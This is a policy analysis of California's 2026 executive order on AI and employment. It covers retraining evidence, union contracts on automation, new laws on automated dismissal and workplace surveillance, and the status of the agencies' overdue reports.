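Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of sector programs and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%, largely because participants moved into better-paid kinds of work. However, these programs turned away many applicants, and most participants had earned low wages. A representative used to earning $62,400 might gain less, since a job that is a large raise for someone earning $25,000 could still be a pay cut for the representative.

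Dislocated workers are more like people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but the evidence on retraining those people is mixed. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared people in Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered long training and extended income support, with similar unemployed people. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group, partly because many had spent so long in training.

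Benjamin Hyman (2018), who later worked on the wage-insurance study, used a better comparison. Some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on which investigator happened to review the petition. Workers whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The study can't separate the effect of training from the effect of income support.

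*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman and three coauthors, is the most relevant recent study. It covers 1.6 million periods of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023 and compares trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than workers from low-exposure occupations. Among exposed workers, those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

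This wasn't a randomized trial, so the trainees may have been more motivated than the people they were compared with. The gains were also concentrated in the most recent years, when employers were struggling to fill jobs. Hiring is now slow and AI can do much more than in 2023, so the same courses could produce smaller gains.

### What to train for

Counselors can steer the representative toward work that AI can't easily do, work that uses AI heavily, or skills useful in many jobs.

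| Approach | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-exposure work | Nursing assistant, heating technician | AI can do few of the tasks today | Low pay, or long training |
| AI-using work | Computer support, data analysis | Often pays better and builds on office experience | AI takes over the entry-level tasks |
| General skills | Handling difficult customers, spreadsheets, using AI | Useful in many jobs and quick to learn | No particular employer is waiting |

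A low exposure score alone is a poor guide for choosing a new job. Nursing assistants score low, but many earn far less than the representative did. Truck drivers also score low, because the scores measure what language models can do and leave out self-driving trucks. If thousands of former office workers train for the same safe job, its wages may fall.

Training for work that uses AI has the opposite problem. Computer-support jobs were an excellent target when Per Scholas ran its trial, but answering routine technical questions is now close to the work the representative lost to software. A beginner would also compete with young graduates who are having trouble getting hired. This training makes more sense for someone who already has knowledge to combine with AI, such as a marketing manager who learns to check and direct automated campaigns.

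General skills are safer but vague. They work best as part of a course for a specific job, such as one that teaches medical-office staff to use AI for appointment letters and to spot its mistakes.

Official forecasts can't settle the choice either. The California Workforce Development Board (2025) expects the state to have 1.7 million more jobs in 2033 than in 2023, but that estimate is adapted from national projections, and AI can change a great deal in ten years. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *California's AI Workforce Advantage* argues for planning around tasks and skills instead of the number of people in each occupation. That would help boards see that an employer may need fewer people to answer routine questions and more to handle complaints, though retrained workers would still need to find an employer hiring for that mix of tasks.

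Asking how quickly the training would pay for itself is more practical than looking for a job that AI will never change. Suppose the representative could immediately take a job at $835 a week but instead spends 14 weeks on a $3,000 course. With $11,690 in lost wages, the total cost is about $14,700. If the course leads to a job that pays $5,000 a year more, it pays for itself in about three years. A two-year course would cost nearly $87,000 in lost wages alone and would have to raise pay by about $29,000 a year to pay for itself as quickly.

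Short courses or paid training make more sense the less certain the future of the target job is. A two-year nursing course can still be worth it, because it leads to a large raise in an occupation where much of the work is physical. Spending two years training for an entry-level office job would be much riskier.

A reasonable plan for the representative would begin with employers that are hiring now and need someone who can deal with upset customers. Public agencies are one place to look. The state workforce board cites a report that 31% of public-sector occupations in California have fewer than one local candidate for each opening. Some of these jobs are also exposed to AI, so the representative should ask what software the agency plans to buy before committing to a long course.

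### Measuring whether training worked

Completion rates mostly show whether students stayed in a course. Among California's dislocated workers, 78% of those measured earned a credential, but the typical participant who found work earned only $835 a week. Schools can also raise completion rates by admitting the applicants most likely to finish or by making the course easier.

Job-placement rates are more useful than completion rates, but they don't show how many people would have found jobs without the training. Suppose 100 laid-off support agents start a $3,000 course, 85 complete it and 70 have jobs six months later. If 66 of 100 similar agents found jobs without the course, it led to only four additional jobs, at a cost of $75,000 each. The course could still be worthwhile if its graduates earned much more, which the placement rate doesn't measure.

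The best measure of a retraining course is total earnings over at least three years for everyone who started, including those who dropped out, compared with similar people who didn't get a place. For displaced workers, the state should also report how their new pay compares with their old pay. A course that moves people who lost $62,400 jobs into $30,000 jobs may be better than nothing, but it shouldn't count as a full success.

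It also matters whether people use what they learned. In the national adult program, only 37.4% of those who left training were reported to have found related work. California would struggle to check whether its own graduates do because its employment records don't include occupations. The records can show that a graduate works for a school district, but not whether the person is a teacher or a janitor, as Su Jin Jez of the nonprofit California Competes told CalMatters. Adding job titles to employers' quarterly wage reports would solve much of the problem and help the state track AI's effects on jobs.

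Boards should look at the results for each year's starting students separately, because AI can change a target job while the course stays on the approved list. If 80% of the people who started in 2025 found related work but only 50% of those who started in 2027 did, the average of the two rates would still be 65%. A board that looked only at that average would keep sending people into a shrinking occupation.

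## Giving workers a say in how AI is introduced

Retraining usually starts after an employer has decided to automate. Workers have more influence before that decision, and they can use it most effectively through a union contract. In directive 4, Newsom asked LWDA to review how unions and employers are dealing with AI in collective bargaining.

Some union contracts already require notice, consent or extra pay when an employer introduces new technology, but most private-sector workers don't have a union. Three laws that Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, will give California employees some protection from automated firing and AI surveillance, whether or not they belong to a union. The laws don't prevent companies from replacing workers with AI.

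### What a union can bargain over

Federal law requires private employers to bargain with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". These include using software to discipline staff. The law is less clear on whether a company has to bargain over the decision to automate. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company could close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, but had to bargain over the effects, such as severance. A union that wants a say in the decision to automate is therefore safer writing that right into its contract.

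### Writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, AI-written text didn't count as literary material, so a studio couldn't use a chatbot's draft to deny a writer credit. Studios had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. They couldn't require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The studios also had to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their plans for AI.

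The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and it didn't guarantee anyone work. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell 42% in the 2023–24 season, largely because studios were ordering fewer shows.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio needed the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of how it would use the copy. If the copy replaced days a day performer would have worked, the studio had to pay for them. At the 2025–26 minimum of $1,246 a day, an actor whose copy replaced three days of work would get $3,738.

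Limits on characters generated entirely by AI were weaker. A studio that used one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over it, but didn't need the union's permission.

The writers' contract ran until May 1, 2026, and the actors' until June 30. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game agreement added another protection by letting performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep producing the strikers' performances without them.

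A performer's consent may not satisfy a union. In 2025, for example, the game *Fortnite* introduced an AI version of Darth Vader's voice with the agreement of the family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who made it famous. SAG-AFTRA still filed a federal complaint, arguing that the company had failed to bargain with the union before replacing work its members could do.

### The ports

California's ports have the longest record of bargaining over automation. In 1960, the West Coast longshore union agreed to let employers bring in labor-saving machinery. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen and paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. These longshoremen shared in the gains, but the guarantees didn't cover newer, partly registered workers or people who would never get a job on the docks.

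The union accepted fully automated terminals in its 2008 contract in exchange for the work of maintaining the machines. The effect on jobs is disputed. The Economic Roundtable estimated in a union-funded 2022 study that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. In a study for the employers the same year, Michael Nacht and Larry Henry found that paid hours at the two terminals had risen 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. Both could be right, because a terminal that handles much more cargo can add hours while using less labor per container.

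Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts took a harder line. Their contract, which runs through 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment. This protects more jobs in the short run but gives up savings that workers and employers could have shared.

### Offices and call centers

In 1980, AT&T agreed with the Communications Workers of America to give at least six months' notice of major technological changes and discuss them with the union in joint committees. The notice gave telephone operators time to seek transfers, but it couldn't stop the occupation from shrinking. The United States once had hundreds of thousands of operators and now has only a few thousand.

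A newer clause in the contract for journalists at the news company Politico requires 60 days' notice before the company introduces AI that would materially affect their work. The contract also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products, one that published live summaries of political events and another that generated reports for subscribers. This is good evidence that a notice clause can be enforced when it sets a specific number of days and an outsider settles disputes. But the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, a long time for a fast-changing product.

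Other unions have bargained over what happens after a job disappears. In 2023, Las Vegas hospitality workers won severance of $2,000 per year of service for people laid off because of technology, as well as training for jobs that new technology creates.

For the 60 customer-support representatives in the layoff-notice example, the most useful contract would combine six months' notice, first claim on other jobs at the company, paid training for those jobs, and severance for anyone who doesn't get one. A ban on the software would protect them for longer, but the company could lose business to rivals that use it, or move the work elsewhere.

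### Most workers have no contract

Only 5.9% of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in 2024. California's rate was 14.5%, but that includes public employees, who are much more likely to be members. Lessons from the writers and dockworkers may not easily apply to other workers, because both groups could shut down an industry by striking. A company replacing its support agents with software may have little to fear if they strike.

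For everyone else, the unions turned to legislation. *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) reported that in February the California Labor Federation asked for limits on managers' use of predictive AI, advance notice of AI-related job cuts and curbs on workplace surveillance. By October the federation had a narrower version of each. SB 951 covers the layoff notices, and the table shows the other three laws.

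| Law | Starts | When it applies | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | July 1, 2027 | An employer uses an automated system to decide on discipline or dismissal | Never rely on the system alone; if relying on it primarily, have a person corroborate the result and notify the employee |
| AB 1883 | January 1, 2027 | An employer monitors employees with an AI tool | Not use the tool to infer or predict emotions, or to collect data from the brain or nervous system |
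| AB 1331 | January 1, 2027 | An employer monitors employees in a workplace bathroom | Stop, unless a court orders the monitoring; generally let employees leave tracking devices outside |

Neither surveillance law sets its own start date, so both take effect in January under California's general rule. All three laws cover public and private employers and exempt some aerospace and defense work. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce them, with civil penalties of up to $500 per violation.

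### Dismissal by software

Suppose a call center's software scores 200 agents on speed and customer ratings, then recommends dismissing the lowest ten. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), if a manager relies primarily on the scores, a person must corroborate each decision with evidence such as evaluations, personnel files, examples of the agent's work or interviews. The company can't use a score that the evidence doesn't support.

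The company must give each dismissed agent a written notice saying that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result, along with a human contact. The agent can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

The review could still be superficial. The reviewer can corroborate a score with the same data that produced it, so they could confirm that an agent's calls were long without asking whether the agent handled the hardest complaints. "Primarily" is undefined, so a company could avoid both the corroboration and notice requirements by saying that the score was only one of several factors.

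The law partly deals with this by requiring the employer to prove that it followed the law once someone shows that it used an automated system. But the burden shifts only if the system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording apparently left over from an earlier draft. An employer that has dismissed someone could argue that the burden does not shift. That argument looks weak, because the same sentence requires the employer to prove that it followed the law when making the "disciplinary or termination decision".

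If each dismissal in the example counted as one violation, the penalty for all ten would be $5,000. A court could also award punitive damages and legal fees, which would probably worry a large company more.

A union can agree to waive SB 947, but only in a contract that does so explicitly, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management". Unionized workers could therefore replace the legal minimum with protections better suited to their jobs.

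### Why Newsom vetoed the first version

Newsom vetoed the previous bill, SB 7, on October 13, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The bill would have required employers to give workers and job applicants written notice that they used automated systems in employment decisions. Ogletree, an employment law firm, reported that Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "overly broad restrictions" and said the bill didn't directly address misuse.

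Newsom also thought the bill would burden employers "using even the most innocuous tools", according to the CHRO Association's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Major California Workplace AI Law*. He first wanted to see how well existing regulations worked. The state's privacy agency had just finished rules on automated decisions about consumers and workers, which businesses must follow from January 2027. SB 947 leaves those rules in place.

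SB 947 addresses the complaint about breadth by requiring employers to notify only workers they have already disciplined or dismissed mainly because of a system's output. It doesn't limit automated decisions about hiring or pay, so it doesn't help young applicants rejected by software, even though AI's clearest effect on jobs so far has been on hiring.

Legislators weakened the bill further in 2026 by removing an appeals process, workers' right to sue and coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would also have entitled workers to a copy of their last 12 months of data instead of a description. Losing the right to sue matters most, because a dismissed agent now depends on a public official taking up the case. The summary that GovBuddy prints above the law describes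 an old draft, under which workers could still sue.

### Emotions and bathrooms

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser, has had trouble with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. AB 1883 seems aimed at tools like this, but it may not cover them all. An employer could argue that its software measures how a worker sounds to callers, not what the worker feels. The Labor Commissioner or a court will have to decide whether scoring empathy means inferring an "emotional state".

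An early draft of AB 1883 would also have banned employers from using surveillance to learn about legally protected activity, such as union organizing, or to analyze how people walk, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* shows that hospitals opposed the bill as part of a coalition and that Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, which could lead to disputes over who may sue.

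The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) bans ordinary cameras and location trackers in bathrooms, as well as AI surveillance. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, described only a ban on "AI surveillance" there. Employers may still record when someone enters and leaves, and may require people to carry a badge or personal alarm for identification or safety, as long as the device has no AI and doesn't detect or record sound or video. Earlier drafts covered break rooms, locker rooms and off-duty hours.

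### The bills Newsom refused

Unions had pushed for nine AI bills, and Newsom signed seven, according to Johnson. He vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

SB 903 would have prevented companies from replacing mental health workers with AI. Licensed professionals could have used AI for limited support, but it couldn't have treated clients on its own, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) lists final votes of 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly. Both far exceed the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California legislators haven't overridden one in more than 40 years.

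AB 2575 would have protected health care workers from retaliation for overriding an AI recommendation. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it would also have stopped a company from avoiding liability for a harmful AI tool by blaming a worker who failed to override it. National Nurses United argued that nurses needed this protection to use their clinical judgment.

Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires licensed professionals, not AI, to make the decisions in patient care. But a nurse with the authority to overrule a system may hesitate if they could lose their job for it, and AB 2575 dealt directly with that problem.

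### What unions and employers say

Union leaders mostly defended the laws as a minimum. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, called the nine bills "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI", Lost Coast Outpost reported. Gonzalez said that SB 947 should have been stronger, but that nobody should suffer the indignity of being fired by an algorithm without human oversight. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, accepts that employers use AI to raise productivity and save money. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), he presented human review as a way to prevent abuses.

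Employers' main complaint is that the rules overlap. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) warned that SB 947 would add review, notice and data duties on top of existing regulations. The law reduces the overlap by excusing employers that follow its notice rules from giving substantially similar notices under other state laws, except for those required by the privacy agency's rules and some rules on work quotas.

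Complying should take little extra work at companies where managers already make the decisions. Checking one dismissal might take an hour or two, which is reasonable when someone's livelihood is at stake. Employers have a stronger objection to the vague wording, because a manager who always looks at a score can't easily tell when it becomes the "primary" reason.

### Replacing jobs is still legal

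SB 947 governs how an employer uses software to judge its employees, but doesn't restrict using software to do their work. If the customer-service company decides that it needs only 160 of its 200 agents because a chatbot answers routine questions, SB 947 gives nobody the right to challenge that decision. The law could apply when the company chooses which 40 agents to lay off. If it relied primarily on automated scores, it would probably have to corroborate each choice, although the law doesn't define "termination decision" and the company might argue that layoffs don't count.

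A few lesser-known laws limit the replacement of workers with AI in particular jobs. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, SB 928 prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people.

AB 1609 is the most relevant to call centers. It requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A company that automated its support would still need people to take those calls, so the law could save some jobs. But it doesn't set a minimum number of agents, and companies will need fewer of them if most customers settle for the chatbot.

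### Consulting the public

Directive 14 tells agencies to use the findings of Engaged California, giving people without a union another way to be heard. The state began this online program in 2025, drawing on Taiwan's experience with digital democracy. In the first rounds, the state asked survivors of the Los Angeles fires about recovery and state employees about making government more efficient. Participants submit ideas and respond to one another's, which can show officials where people agree and why.

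Those rounds relied on volunteers, so they are a poor measure of how many Californians hold a view. If half the state is very worried about AI, but those people are three times as likely to sign up, they will make up 75% of participants, whether 500 or 50,000 people take part. An online process also tends to miss people who have little free time or poor internet access, or who aren't comfortable writing in the languages it offers.

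Random invitations would make a consultation on AI and work more representative. In 2024, Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit for an online discussion of deepfake advertising. It then chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. Some bias remained because people could ignore the message, but the organizers could correct for differences in age, gender and region.

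Agencies can use volunteers' contributions for ideas and examples even if percentages based on them are unreliable. A support agent might explain that the company's AI passes only the angriest customers to human agents, which no unemployment statistic would show. LWDA could then ask unions and employers whether other call centers have the same problem and whether any contract addresses it.

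## Judging what the agencies delivered

The order set deadlines for ten tasks, and all ten deadlines have passed. EDD launched its unemployment dashboard early. As of December 5, 2026, searches of state websites and news coverage had found no public copy of anything else the agencies had to deliver by a fixed date. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the agencies recommended or whether they finished the other work on time.

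The agencies may still have met every deadline, because Newsom asked them to send most of this work to him and didn't require anyone to publish it. But many of the changes they might propose need a new law, and legislators can't easily act on those proposals without reading the reports.

### The record so far

| Product | Due | Must it go to the governor? | Public copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | August 19 | No, EDD launches it | Yes, since June 25 |
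| Review of research on AI and jobs | August 19 | Yes | None found |
| Review of collective bargaining | October 15 | Not stated | None found |
| Review of training programs | October 15 | Not stated | None found |
| Options for AI that serves the public | October 15 | Yes | None found |
| Cal-WARN recommendations | November 17 | Yes | None found |
| Safety-net review | November 17 | Yes | None found |
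| Work Share workplan | November 17 | Yes | None found |
| Service opportunities | November 17 | Not stated | None found |
| Recommendations on access to training | November 17 | Yes | None found |

The search was less thorough for the training, Work Share and service products than for the others. New pages can also take months to appear in search results, so the search could have missed a report from November that is already online.

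Some of these tasks may never produce a document. LWDA has to "review" collective bargaining and training programs, which it could do through meetings and internal notes. The service task requires it to "identify, promote and enhance" opportunities, so the result should be placements for unemployed people rather than a report.

The agencies have been working on the same problems in other ways. A July 24 post by the California Employment Development Department, which LWDA reposted on its site, lists the tracker, the grant to develop a workforce strategy and the AI-literacy pilot. It doesn't mention the research review, which was due less than four weeks later. The omission is weak evidence of a delay, since the post mainly announced the tracker.

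### Why a finished report can stay private

Agencies had to send six of the products to the governor, and sending them was enough to meet that requirement. The governor called for "widespread publicity" only for the order itself.

Reports that a statute requires are easier to track. For example, the Government Operations Agency must send the Legislature its plan for CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, by January 1, 2027. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the plan to estimate what the cluster would cost to build and maintain. California Agency Reports, a public register, lists the plan under *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, with the due date and spaces for the filing date and a link. If those spaces are still empty in January, the plan may be late.

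The same agency had to give the governor its options on public-interest AI by October 15, but people can find out whether it did only by asking.

### The safety report is a different document

On November 18, the day after the last deadline in the May jobs order, Newsom released an 85-page report on AI safety. The report came from a separate order he issued in September. Its main recommendations cover independent oversight of AI companies, enforceable safety standards and emergency shutdowns of dangerous models, rather than layoffs or retraining.

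Outside experts could start checking the safety report as soon as it was published. *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions that the Governor of California released the next day, includes a comment from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. He praised the report but noted that it left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the independent inspectors. Nobody outside government can check the Cal-WARN recommendations until they are released.

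Newsom said on December 1 that he would sign another safety order the following week, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. It would let agencies prepare to carry out safety bills that four lawmakers have drafted. He said the order is meant to strengthen AI safety rules, so it is unlikely to make up for any of the missing work on jobs.

### How to ask for the reports

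Anyone can request state documents under the California Public Records Act, without living in California or giving a reason. Naming a specific document helps, such as "the recommendations on Cal-WARN that LWDA provided to the governor under directive 2 of Executive Order N-6-26". The request could also cover the email or letter that accompanied the recommendations, which would show when LWDA sent them.

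The agency has 10 days to decide whether it has records it must release, and can take up to 14 more in unusual circumstances. If LWDA received a request on Monday, December 7, it would have to answer by December 17, or by December 31 with the full extension. It would then have to estimate when it would hand over the documents, and the handover could take much longer.

The Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) might refuse a request under the California Public Records Act. The act exempts correspondence with the governor and his staff, and it lets agencies withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosing it. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that the correspondence exemption didn't cover Governor George Deukmejian's appointment calendars, but it let him withhold them because releasing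 them could have revealed how he made decisions.

LWDA could argue that unpublished advice deserves similar protection. The requester could reply that these are finished reports on a public assignment, and that a summary of academic research reveals little about the governor's thinking. An agency generally has to release the factual parts of a document if it can reasonably separate them from the exempt parts. A requester can sue over a refusal, and if they win, the agency usually pays their legal fees.

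Even if LWDA refuses to release the Cal-WARN recommendations, its reply can help show whether they exist. They presumably do if it says it is withholding them, but it probably hasn't finished them if it says it has no record of them.

After January 4, it would be better to request records from the agencies, which keep their own copies, than from the governor's office. A departing governor's records go to the State Archives, and he can restrict access to the nonpublic ones for 50 years or until his death, whichever is later.

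Legislators have a simpler option, which is to ask the head of LWDA about the reports at a public hearing.

### What to look for in them

A recommendation is much easier to act on if it says who should do what, by when and at what cost. For example, a workplan might say that EDD will email every employer covered by Cal-WARN about Work Share by March and try to double the number of participating employers by the end of 2027. It would also give the current number so that anyone could check the result. A recommendation that "California should raise awareness of Work Share" would technically answer the order, but it would be harder to act on.

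The research review should identify a measure that would show trouble before unemployment claims do, such as hiring of people under 25, and say how large a change should prompt the state to act. Daily Journal's *Newsom AI order puts employers on notice* reported that LWDA would use this review to develop its November recommendations. That would be sensible, but the order doesn't require it, so a reader has reason to check whether the later reports use the review. For example, if the review found that AI mainly reduces hiring, a safety-net report that discussed only severance would miss many of the people affected.

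The main test of LWDA's Cal-WARN recommendations is whether the agency took account of SB 951. Newsom signed the bill before the recommendations were due, so advice to make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs would already have been out of date. LWDA could still recommend changes to Cal-WARN's size thresholds, notice period and penalties, which Littler noted SB 951 left unchanged.

The safety-net review should include costs and who would pay them. If it recommends a higher unemployment benefit, it should also address the unemployment fund's $22 billion debt, which is the hardest part. The bargaining review would be most useful if it covered which protections could work for people without a union, such as a fixed notice period before new software arrives.

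### From a recommendation to a change

Agencies can carry out some ideas themselves, but others need a new law, money or both. The table lists possible recommendations because the real ones aren't public.

| Possible recommendation | What it needs | Earliest likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tell more employers about Work Share | A decision by EDD and some staff time | Within weeks |
| Publish examples of when AI is a "substantial" cause of a layoff | Guidance from EDD | Within weeks |
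| Pay for the Employee Ownership Hub | Money in the state budget | July 2027 |
| Apply Cal-WARN to smaller layoffs | A new law | January 2028 |
| Raise the $450 weekly unemployment benefit | A new law and a way to pay for it | January 2028 |
| Make most private employers bargain over AI | An act of Congress | Outside the state's control |

EDD can issue guidance quickly, but guidance doesn't bind a court. If EDD advised that AI is a substantial cause of layoffs when it accounts for a quarter of them, an employer could still argue for a different threshold. A binding regulation would need authority from the Legislature, at least 45 days for public comment and a legal review, which together usually take months.

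The last row reflects a limit on what LWDA's bargaining review can achieve. Federal law governs bargaining at most private companies and largely prevents states from setting their own rules, but California has more freedom to change the rules for state and local government employees.

### The 2027 calendar

Because the Legislature's last session ended on August 31, Newsom had almost no chance to sign a law based on the November recommendations himself.

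The state constitution fixes some of the dates below, and the others follow the Legislature's usual schedule.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | A new two-year session begins, and members can introduce bills |
| January 4, 2027 | Xavier Becerra takes office |
| By January 10 | The governor proposes a budget |
| Second half of February | Deadline for introducing most bills |
| Mid-May | The governor revises the budget proposal |
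| June 15 | Deadline for the Legislature to pass the budget |
| Mid-September | The Legislature finishes for the year |
| Mid-October | Deadline for the governor to sign or veto the last bills |
| January 1, 2028 | Most new laws take effect |

A bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house agree that it is urgent.

Becerra has only six days between taking office and the deadline for his first budget proposal. A funding request left out of that proposal could still go into the May revision. LWDA's reports would be most useful to his staff if they had them now.

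### What Becerra might do

If Becerra keeps the order, any late report would go to him, because the order asks agencies to report to "the Governor". He can also appoint a new head of LWDA, who may have little interest in finishing or defending a predecessor's recommendations.

Becerra has been clearer about AI safety than about jobs. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to the safety guidelines Newsom had just announced, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November, as governor-elect, Becerra called the safety report a starting point. He said he intended to "move quickly with the Legislature" and promised laws on safety standards, independent checks, incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement doesn't mention jobs, and it isn't clear whether he will keep the May order.

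Safety bills will therefore have a head start in 2027. Voters may care more about jobs. In a Pew Research poll cited by Lost Coast Outpost, Americans gave job loss as their main reason for worrying about AI.

Some of the work will continue whatever Becerra decides. SB 951 requires the California Employment Development Department (EDD) to publish quarterly totals of AI-related layoffs and to report on hiring by January 2028, and only the Legislature can remove those duties. No such law protects the tracker or the summaries of business feedback. EDD plans to update the tracker on December 17, its last planned update before Newsom leaves office. If the business summaries appear twice a year as ordered, most will be due under Becerra.

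### Did Newsom only order studies?

Unions welcomed the order but wanted more than research. Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation told CalMatters in May that "we have to take action now". After Newsom signed new laws in September, she told CalMatters that he was "starting to lead on this issue", but still wanted stronger rules on AI in health care. She was more positive because of those laws, so her praise is weak evidence about the order.

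Employers' lawyers disagreed about how much the studies mattered. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers* suggested that employers could use the Cal-WARN review to argue for delaying SB 951 until the review was finished. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made that argument, but legislators passed the bill. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned that employers who treated the order as a distant policy debate would probably be "caught flat-footed". The firm exaggerated when it described "a WARN Act rebuilt for AI automation", because LWDA only had to recommend changes.

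Young (2026), in *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI?*, told members of an employers' association that the order didn't change the law but signaled that changes were coming, which was a fair reading. But her July description of SB 951 was out of date. She wrote that the bill would require 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 people, when legislators had already changed this to 60 days and 50 people.

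Economists' assessments of the order as a whole are hard to find. Their research partly justifies Newsom's decision to study the problem first, because it remains unclear how much of the hiring slowdown is due to AI. It also supports Gonzalez's impatience, since young people in occupations exposed to AI were already faring worse in the job market when Newsom signed the order.

The governor's office has responded in two ways to the criticism that the order is just a set of studies. In May, it announced that agencies would develop new policies as well as gather data (Governor of California, 2026). In September, it presented the new workplace laws as building on the order.

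The September claim is misleading if it implies that the order produced SB 951 and the No Robo Bosses Act. The Senate had passed both bills before Newsom signed the order, and unions and legislators would probably have sent them to him without it.

The May reply is stronger because the dashboard exists and EDD has paid for work on the playbook. In June, LWDA secretary Stewart Knox said the tracker would help the state "respond early" (Governor of California, 2026). But most of the tasks with deadlines were reviews or recommendations, so Gonzalez's criticism still largely holds. In his first week, Becerra could publish whatever the agencies sent to Newsom so the public can judge it.
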